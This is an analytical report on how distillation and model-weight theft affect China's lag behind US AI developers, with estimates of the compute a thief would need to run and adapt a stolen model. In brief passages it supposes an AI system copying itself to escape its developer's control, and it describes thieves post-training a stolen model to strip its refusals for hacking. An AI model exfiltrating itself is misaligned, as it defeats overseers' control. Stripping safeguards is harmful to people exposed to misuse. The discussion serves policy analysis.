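The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so using it required no deception.

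These errors do not undermine the basic accusation. Companies can see their own logs, and three that compete with each other described much the same behaviour. They have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals, but Toner, who thinks distillation is only one of several causes of China's progress, also considers the evidence for the accusation strong.

### China's reply, and ordinary distillation

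China denies the charge. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaint a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", CNN reported. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that China's AI development reflected its self-reliance and its strength in science and technology. She urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and to cooperate more with China. In April the embassy had dismissed a similar White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of these replies addresses the accounts or the lists of models.

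Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Anthropic and the three agencies acknowledge. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models. The American complaint is about using false accounts, evading regional restrictions and breaching terms of service that forbid using the answers to build a competing product. Toner describes the breach as contractual, and Just Security says it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Just Security also acknowledges the charge of hypocrisy, since US developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

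The legal question matters little for measuring a lead, because an ability shortens the lag by the same amount whether the follower bought, copied or stole it.

### The argument that distillation saves compute and spreads

CNAS argues that distillation gives China's developers new abilities and also saves them compute, because American chips generate the training data. It adds that the abilities spread, because once one Chinese company has acquired them and published its model, every other company can distil that model freely.

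CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on worked examples that Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of the exchanges would be orders of magnitude larger than that set, but a third would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. MiniMax's share would be far larger than the R1 set. These figures exclude any undetected campaigns.

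The direct saving in compute is probably small. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much calculation as training the same model on one, so generating 400 billion tokens is equivalent to training on about 130 billion. That is a little over 1 per cent of an illustrative pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so the true saving could be several times larger, but it would still be modest.

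The indirect saving could be much larger. A model learning to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning fails at most of them at first, and each failure uses compute. A student model that has first been trained on good solutions fails less often. Its developer also avoids some of the experiments to find out which training data helps. Without the teacher model, the follower could not have generated answers of that quality however much it spent, because it had no model good enough.

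Distillation does spread abilities among Chinese companies, but that alone doesn't shorten China's lag, because analysts measure a country's lag by its best model. When other companies distil from that model, they catch up with the best Chinese company, while the distance between that company and the American frontier stays the same. The lag shortens only if one of the others goes on to build a better model, which becomes more likely when more companies are close behind.

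CNAS also argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for capable companies in a fiercely competitive market to spend so much on distillation if it were not worthwhile. That seems right, but saving a few weeks might be enough to make it worthwhile. It also cites remarks by Chinese researchers, one of whom urged the country's AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data. This evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend on distillation, but the data industry may be small because distillation is cheaper, and China could build it up if distillation were cut off.

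### How much of the short lag it explains

A clean test of distillation would train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and keep everything else the same. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this for a leading Chinese model, because it would require the company's base model, its private data and the distilled answers, and each full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has tested publicly available distilled models, and CNAS reports that distillation meaningfully improved performance on specific benchmarks. These results show that the method works, but they cannot be converted into months of lead.

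Test scores don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that distillation would produce this pattern, because programming skill is easy to extract, but so would a decision to use scarce compute on skills that customers pay for. Tuning to well-known tests could also explain the pattern, and may have inflated the scores of DeepSeek's V4.

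China's lag has averaged about seven months since 2023 and is still about seven. If distillation were the main reason the lag is short, it should have shrunk after the campaigns began in late 2024. This test is rough, because the campaigns may have started earlier than the agencies know, and distillation could have offset the effect of American chip controls. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute in 2025 and China 14 per cent. Given that gap, even a constant lag needs explaining.

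ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. The public lag is six to seven months, which suggests that following closely shortens it by about seven months in total. That is an upper limit for distillation, since several other channels also contribute.

- Published research gives followers ideas they can test themselves.
- Open-weight models, including American ones, can be downloaded, studied and distilled without deceiving anyone.
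- Researchers who change jobs carry methods with them.
- Second-hand or stolen training data can replace some of what a teacher would supply. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading US developers.

Chinese engineers' own work would continue if the other channels closed, so it does not belong on this list. Toner calls the engineers genuinely innovative and thinks that distillation is probably not the main reason they keep up and that several other factors matter at least as much. The three agencies, however, call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the answers but not how much their models improved.

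Toner's judgement seems better supported. If distillation accounts for no more than half of the benefit of following, it shortens the lag by at most about three and a half months. If the agencies are right, it could shorten the lag by five months or more. The best guess from this evidence is three months, with anything from one to five plausible, but it depends heavily on ChinaTalk's modelled figure.

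### Why copying alone does not put a follower ahead

A distiller can't start copying a model until the developer releases it, after months of internal use, but it can then move fast. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so the data must have gone into the last stages of training.

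If a student model could match its teacher just by copying its answers, the public lag could be as short as a month or two. The actual lag is longer, which suggests that distillation transfers only part of the teacher's ability and that the student's own pretraining limits the rest. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes Moonshot's claim that K3 is on par with Fable 5. But K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when government testers had it write software exploits. Developers train their models to refuse many such requests, so there may have been fewer good answers to copy.

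A student can still beat its teacher at particular tasks. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem in 30 per cent of attempts. If the follower asks each question eight times and keeps only answers that pass a check, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent. The student then learns from correct solutions to nearly every problem and may end up more reliable than the teacher. A follower can also combine the strengths of several teachers, as the agencies say the Chinese companies try to do, or use a teacher to grade the student's own attempts, so that the student can find solutions the teacher never produced.

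These methods work best where the follower can check answers easily, as in mathematics and programming. To get ahead in general, it would need better pretraining, better methods or more compute than the leader, and a teacher's answers don't directly provide any of these. As a follower nears the frontier, fewer models are worth copying. If it overtook them all, it would have to advance without a better model to copy, as the leader does now, and years of distillation would have given it less reason to practise doing so. Theft similarly displaced research in East Germany.

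## Checking whether the thief has the compute to run a stolen model

The number and speed of a thief's chips limit what the thief can do with a stolen model. China has enough chips to run many thousands of copies of a stolen frontier model. But it would have trouble using the model as widely as the leader does, because Chinese companies are already short of compute for the models they have.

### What running a model takes

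A chip works quickly only on data in the fast memory beside its processor, so the thief needs enough chips to hold the whole weights file in that memory. Leading AI chips have roughly 80 to 290 gigabytes each, and a frontier model may take up a terabyte or more, so engineers split the model across a group of chips with fast connections between them. Each loaded copy of the model is called an instance.

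Epoch AI distinguishes two stages in producing an answer. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time and reread the weights for every token, so the speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An instance can work on many jobs at once, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each, but each job needs some memory of its own for a record of the text so far.

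The thief also needs inference software, which divides the model among the chips, schedules jobs and turns the model's calculations into instructions for a particular kind of chip. Developers have written most of this software for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA tools. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA for its Ascend chips, far less mature.

### When the thief's chips are different

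The same weights work on any chip, but the software that runs them does not. Google runs its models on its own TPU chips. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon, which also makes its own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes none of these chips are in China. A thief that took Anthropic's inference code along with the weights might have to rewrite much of it for other chips.

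Chinese engineers have experience with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, DeepSeek has worked with them for more than a year and recently released tools to help other developers use them. Huawei's chip-design arm says the main obstacle was software and that it has eased over the past 18 months. Huawei has an interest in saying this because it sells the chips, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Ascends, which is harder than running a finished one. A capable team could probably get a stolen model working within weeks, and might need a few more weeks to make it run efficiently.

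A thief running the model on Huawei chips would still lose some speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the newer Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of it above the H100. Part of the disagreement may come from number formats. The Ascend 950 does twice as many calculations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and the H100 has no special support for 4-bit numbers. A thief could take advantage of this by compressing the weights from 8 bits to 4, which would also halve the memory the model needs but reduce its quality somewhat.

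The table shows what five chips could do with a 2-terabyte model. The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI and the Nvidia figures from published specifications. The last column, bandwidth divided by memory, is the most tokens per second that each job could receive if the memory were full and the chip had to read all of it for every token.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips to hold 2 TB | Tokens per second per job, at most |
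|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 15 | 34 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 16 | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | 16 | 13 |

Many large models use only part of their weights for each token and can go faster than this. The comparison between chips still shows that Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in running a model than in raw arithmetic. The B300 does almost seven times as many 4-bit calculations per second as the 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast, and probably costs about twice as much. The 950PR is much slower than the others at decoding because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and appears to have used a cheaper kind. Huawei designed that chip for prefill, where slower memory matters less.

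### How many copies a fleet can run

Suppose the thief has 100,000 H200s and the stolen model takes up 2 terabytes, at one byte per weight. The model size is an assumption because developers do not publish the sizes of their frontier models. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so each instance needs at least 15 chips, and the fleet can hold at most about 6,700 instances.

The number of jobs matters more than the number of instances. An instance on 15 chips has 115 gigabytes to spare after loading the weights. If each job needs 5 gigabytes for its record of the text, that is room for 23 jobs per instance, or about 150,000 across the fleet. Spreading each instance over 30 chips raises its spare memory to 2,230 gigabytes, enough for 446 jobs. The fleet then holds half as many instances but can handle about 1.5 million jobs. If each job needed 20 gigabytes because its text was very long, that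 total would fall to about 370,000.

Each job could get at most 34 tokens a second, but chips lose time waiting for each other and processing new prompts, so 10 is a more cautious assumption. That is seven or eight words a second, roughly twice as fast as most people read. At that rate, a 30-chip instance would produce 4,460 tokens a second. This would take about 30 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic even if every token used all the weights, at two calculations per weight, so the assumption seems feasible. On these figures, 100,000 H200s could support 1.5 million parallel workers around the clock. The value of each worker would depend on how good the stolen model is.

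The leader's fleet is harder to convert. Analysts usually measure fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip's H100e is the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second divided by the H100's number, so the measure ignores memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and many newer chips have about as much per H100e. At 80 gigabytes per H100e, OpenAI's fleet had as much memory as 990,000 H200s. It could hold about 66,000 instances at the minimum of 15 chips each, or handle almost 15 million jobs with 30 chips per instance.

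OpenAI used only about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and the rest for research and training. The inference half could run about 7 million jobs, about five times as many as the thief could run if it used all 100,000 of its chips for the stolen model.

### How much compute China and the US developers have

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that China had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, counting both chips in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

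| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer made an independent estimate based on how much compute Chinese models would need and also got about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude. The figure for Chinese-made chips relies on specifications that the chips may not meet in practice, and the total includes chips that have since burned out.

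Estimates of smuggling are especially uncertain because nobody knows how much investigators have missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that they cover about a quarter of the true volume, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster generation.

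Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The US has far more compute than China. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be about 14 million H100e if the world total is 20 million, as ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at around 5 million, which is above the top of ChinaTalk's range for China. Much of this compute serves ordinary cloud customers or runs recommendation systems, so it is better to compare China with the leading developers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e, Anthropic 1.19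 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Including OpenAI, the five had a total of about 6.1 million.

China's total compute was larger than any one American developer's fleet and a bit under half of the five American developers' combined total. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and many others share it, and none of them would willingly give up its chips. The Chinese government could order them to, though that would take compute from work that they and their customers rely on.

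Nvidia's output is growing faster than China's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Measured this way, Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Progress. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production much as uranium at first limited the Soviet bomb project. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it could use only Chinese-made HBM.

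China's supply looks better when measured by memory. If Epoch AI's guess about which chips Huawei will make is right, Huawei's 2026 chips will have enough memory to hold about 90,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model, more than OpenAI's fleet could hold at the end of 2025. But half of those chips are 950PRs, which decode slowly, and OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Even so, a comparison in H100e understates China's ability to run a stolen model.

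China's imports of high-end AI chips have nearly stopped. Nvidia has confirmed that it no longer ships its H200 to China, despite having some US export licences, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. Beijing has also held up about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end AI chip market that year.

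Renting abroad is also becoming harder. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule covering any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), covered chips for such a data centre now require a US licence, and chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese firms' potential access to compute through overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Chinese companies are looking for ways around the rule, so they may keep some of this access.

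Adding Huawei's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's figures would put the compute inside China at about 2.7 million H100e by the end of that year. With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, the total would be about 2.9 million. Both totals count all of Huawei's output as delivered and installed, and leave out smuggling during 2026 and other Chinese manufacturers' output.

### Which uses need a lot of chips

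The table applies the same assumptions to things a thief might do with the model. The workloads are illustrative, and real ones could easily be several times larger or smaller.

| Use | Assumed workload | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model and testing its abilities | one instance | 15 to 30 H200s |
| Finding flaws in software | 100 large programs a day, 100 million tokens each | about 800 H200s |
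| Making training data for the thief's own models | 400 billion tokens in a month | about 1,000 H200s |
| Helping 10,000 engineers | ten jobs running for each engineer | about 7,000 H200s |
| Serving a billion users | half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | about 900,000 H100e |
| Automating AI research at the leader's scale | AI researchers and all their experiments | probably hundreds of thousands of H100e |

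Even the cheapest of these uses can be valuable. Lohn points out that Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos for general use, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. Running one instance would be enough, and the chips for it would cost roughly $300,000 at the prices Epoch AI assumes for Ascends and B300s. Lohn also notes that American companies have a backlog of thousands of software flaws their models have found. A thief who stole that list could use it without running the model.

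The third row shows the advantage a thief could have over a distiller. With the weights, a thief could use about 1,000 chips to generate in a month as many tokens as the highest estimate of the total in all the exchanges Anthropic complained about, without needing fraudulent accounts that could be detected.

None of the first four uses needs a large data centre. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips, but a thief could run each 30-chip instance in a different building, so chips smuggled in small batches would be enough. Hindustan Times reports that one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, but this matters less for a thief than for a developer.

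Serving a billion people would take roughly a third of the compute inside China. Chinese companies already serve many users and could run the stolen model on the same chips in place of their own. But if the stolen model needed more memory and arithmetic for each answer, they would have to serve fewer people or take chips from training. They are already making that kind of choice. Hindustan Times reports that in mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free compute for training, and that Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3. According to The Straits Times, buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

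AI models doing research would need compute both to run and to do experiments. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and much less to final training runs. A thief with less compute than the leader could run thousands of copies of a very good AI researcher, but most of them might be waiting for chips to test their ideas, so the thief's research would speed up less than the leader's.

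### Banerjee's reasons to steal a model, or not to

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists seven considerations for an attacker. He calls the post hastily written, but it usefully separates motives that need very different amounts of compute.

Two of the seven are reasons not to steal. The first is that the thief would make no money selling access to the model, because it could not match the developer's prices without a comparable fleet. This seems right for Russia, Banerjee's example, and for anyone selling to the world market. It is weaker for China. Lohn notes that American companies do not offer their models there and that China's internet controls block them too, so a Chinese company would not have to compete with OpenAI on price at home. The second reason is that the thief would reveal itself. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model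 and then check whether a suspicious product responded to it.

His second reason is that the weights would reveal little about how the developer made the model. He allows an exception for a model that has learned from the company's internal documents. A thief might get such a model to repeat them by running only a single instance.

Banerjee also thinks a thief might sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, but he expects that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them. The market is probably wider, because by the compute estimates a government that wanted the model for hacking or surveillance could run it on a few hundred chips, which many countries have. The price would probably be lower than he suggests, since open-weight models are free and trail the frontier by only a few months.

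In his view the best reason to steal is to get an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He supposes that if a model made its developer's research five times as fast, a thief could speed up its own research by the same factor. This overstates the thief's gain, because the speed-up depends on how many copies of the model and how many experiments a company can run. A Chinese developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would not get the full benefit. It could still get enough to matter, particularly by using the model as a programmer, which takes far fewer chips than using it to replace the research staff.

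The other motives he lists have less to do with a national lead. Criminals or terrorists could remove the model's safeguards and misuse it, which might take only a few dozen chips. Activists could publish the weights, and then every follower with enough chips could run them. Finally, an AI system might copy itself to escape its developer's control, and it would need chips too.

### Whether chip controls make theft harmless

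Export controls limit what China could do with a stolen model, which partly supports the argument that they already protect the American lead and make expensive security unnecessary. China could not match the leader in serving users and automating research at the same time, and Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. For a country with only a few thousand AI chips, the controls would rule out almost every national-scale use.

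The new US rule on remote access to AI chips doesn't stop the smaller uses. Its threshold is the equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a Chinese company could rent almost enough chips for the software search in the table without triggering it. A careful thief would probably keep stolen weights off foreign machines anyway, and China has far more than 750 suitable chips at home.

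A state can also concentrate its compute. About 100,000 H100e is less than 6 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China in the spring. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing is keeping out could handle almost 9 million jobs on the same assumptions, more than OpenAI's inference fleet could at the end of 2025. Beijing is keeping them out to help its own chipmakers, but it might decide differently if it had a stolen model to run.

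Controls also give China more reason to steal. Tencent's president said in November that with less access to advanced chips, his company could need longer to develop a future model. Someone who steals a finished model avoids the training run, the part that needs the most compute in one place. If controls lengthen China's lag, a theft could save more months.

Compute becomes less of an obstacle to the thief over time, as engineers find ways to compress models, read less memory for each token and get more work out of each chip. There is no good estimate of how much this would reduce the compute needed to run a particular stolen model, but the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level has halved about every eight months. If inference improved at the same rate, the thief would need about 55 per cent of the original number of chips after seven months, and an eighth after two years. The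 800 chips needed to find software flaws would fall to 100, which might cost $2 million to $4 million and be affordable for a criminal group.

By the time a thief with few chips could run the stolen model, it would probably be worse than the free ones. Followers catch up in about seven months, so only the first halving or so of the compute needed for inference would come in time to help a thief narrow the lead between countries. The leader would meanwhile use the same improvements on its own newer models. More efficient inference therefore does more to spread dangerous abilities to people with few chips than to help China catch up.

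## Checking whether the thief can build on a stolen model

A thief with enough chips to run a stolen model will still lose its gain as the leader builds better models, unless it can improve the stolen one or use it to develop a successor. That takes most of what a frontier developer has, including data, code, experience and a great deal of compute, and the weights file contains almost none of it.

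How long the gain from a theft lasts depends on whether the thief can build on the stolen model. Suppose a theft puts a follower's best model four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the follower can only run the stolen model, its own work catches up in four months and the gain is gone. If it can continue its research from the stolen model's level, then a year later it may still be ahead of where it would have been without the theft, though a shortage of chips would tend to shrink the gain.

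### What the weights leave out

As Banerjee noted, weights reveal little beyond the architecture. The table lists the main things a follower would still need to build the next model. The costs are rough judgements for a company that already trains large models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

| Missing from the file | How a follower could replace it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | collect public text again, pay experts for examples, have the stolen model write more | moderate |
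| Training code | use its own code or public tools | low |
| Records of failed experiments | repeat the experiments | high, mostly in compute |
| Evaluation methods | write new private tests | moderate, mostly in skilled people's time |

The records of failed experiments are probably the hardest to replace. They include the results of ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. A thief can see from the finished model which architecture the developer chose, but not which alternatives it rejected or why.

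A developer that changes its training methods needs to know whether the new model is better, and public tests don't stay useful for long. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now saturate within months some tests that were designed to be challenging for years. Developers therefore write private tests. A thief could measure its own models against the stolen one, but only until they were as good.

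Public text for pretraining is the easiest data to collect again. Post-training data is harder to collect because much of it consists of expert-written examples and of environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises while a program scores the results. A stolen model can write many of the examples, but today's models are poor at building the environments.

An established developer can supply training code with little effort because it already has its own. A company that had never trained a large model would find this much harder, and the leader's code might not help if the company used different chips.

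### Further training, teaching and research

The simplest way to build on the weights is to train them further. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the cost of adapting a model to a special purpose, including a military one, at as little as $200. That price is only realistic for a fairly small model. Training a 2-terabyte model on the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 would take around 70,000 H200 chip-hours, or two weeks on 200 chips. This assumes that every token uses all the weights and that the chips run at 30 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the training would cost less than $200,000.

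A few dozen engineers with post-training experience could remove a stolen model's refusals, improve its Chinese or specialise it in finding software flaws. Reinforcement learning could add more ability but takes much more compute, because the model has to attempt each problem many times. The developer has already done the most productive post-training it knew of, so the thief would need new tasks or better methods to go much further.

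The thief can also use the stolen model to train a new one with an architecture suited to the thief's chips, a process called distillation. China already has people who do this kind of work. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters found that companies have built software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the material. But the thief still has to pretrain the new model, which takes an experienced team and a large training cluster.

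Finally, the thief can use the model as a researcher. This requires the most from the thief, who needs people to direct the model and chips to run both it and its experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. At $2.50 an hour per chip, $2,400 rents 40 H200s for a day. By this rough measure, a thief with 1,000 researchers and the same spread of use would need at least 50,000 H200s.

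List prices include OpenAI's profit, so the real number could be a half or a quarter of that. Even so, research at this pace would take far more chips per person than the earlier estimate of 7,000 chips for 10,000 engineers, which assumed much lighter use. China could spare 50,000 chips, but the requirement is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that the value of the agents' work at list prices has also recently doubled about every month, which would mean an eightfold rise in three months.

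### What sets the adaptation time

The time a thief needs to adapt a stolen model depends on the intended use. To search for software flaws, the thief has to load the model on its own chips, get the inference software working and learn what the model is good at. To train a new model with it, the thief must also generate the training data and complete a training run. To use the model for research, the thief has to connect it to the research team's code and data and learn which tasks to trust it with.

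In early 2025, after DeepSeek's models had convinced many people that China was catching up, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expected China to steal the leading US models anyway, because he thought the companies' security was inadequate. But DeepSeek's success suggested to him that China would adapt stolen models and secrets faster. Once both countries have the same models, he argued, their differences come from compute, adaptation time and how well each uses the models. He thought compute mattered most because the AI systems can speed up work on the other two.

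The first part of this argument seems right. A company that already runs and trains large models has the chips, the serving software and people who have solved similar problems. Moonshot reportedly used Claude Fable 5's answers in Kimi K3 within about a month of Fable 5's release, which is some evidence that such a company can work quickly.

The main objection is that the important know-how is tacit, so a Chinese team with an American model would lack the experience of the Americans who made it. An economics paper, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), adds that people learn such knowledge by working with experts, so the experts' time limits how fast it spreads.

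China already has a lot of this experience. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them are staying there to work. Others come back from American companies, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work for OpenAI, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Where researchers studied is a crude measure of where they work now, since many of them are in the United States. But with so many trained people, China is not in the position of the Soviet chemists who had never handled plutonium.

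Followers have also reproduced some methods quickly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success partly to its own innovations and partly to distillation from reasoning models, so the four months do not measure how long independent discovery takes. But they show that the need for tacit knowledge did not keep a good team from getting a new kind of model to work.

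AI systems are getting better at reproducing published research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The test is easier than the task a thief often faces, which is to reproduce a method from a description without the code. But a thief that stole a company's code repository would be in a position much like the one the test simulates.

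Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether a model can itself carry tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that language models can acquire it in one technical sense. Collins and Thorne argue instead that collective tacit knowledge exists in communities of people. If they are right, a thief cannot get all of a research team's know-how by stealing its model, however capable the model is.

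Greenblatt's claim that AI systems will shorten their own adaptation is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. In an internal Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. But OpenAI's agents complete only 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing code for running and serving models, which is the work a thief needs to do first. The results may differ because the speed test has a single number to improve, while real serving software must meet many requirements at once.

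One to three months seems a reasonable estimate of how long an established Chinese developer with a current model would need to adapt a stolen one. A thief that wanted the model only for hacking or surveillance might need a few weeks, and one that used it to train its own model might need four to six months. A company without experience of large models could take far longer. Nobody has observed any of these cases.

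### How far a stolen model replaces missing people

In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, which is the fourth of five automation levels above zero. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

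IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A Claude model could be too generous when rating Anthropic's use of Claude. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

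OpenAI's November report gives success rates for particular kinds of work. The table includes figures from a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task given to OpenAI's agents | Share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
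| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Based on these figures, a stolen model would probably do best at tasks a Chinese developer could already give to junior staff, and would help much less in areas where the company lacks experience. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. It said that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

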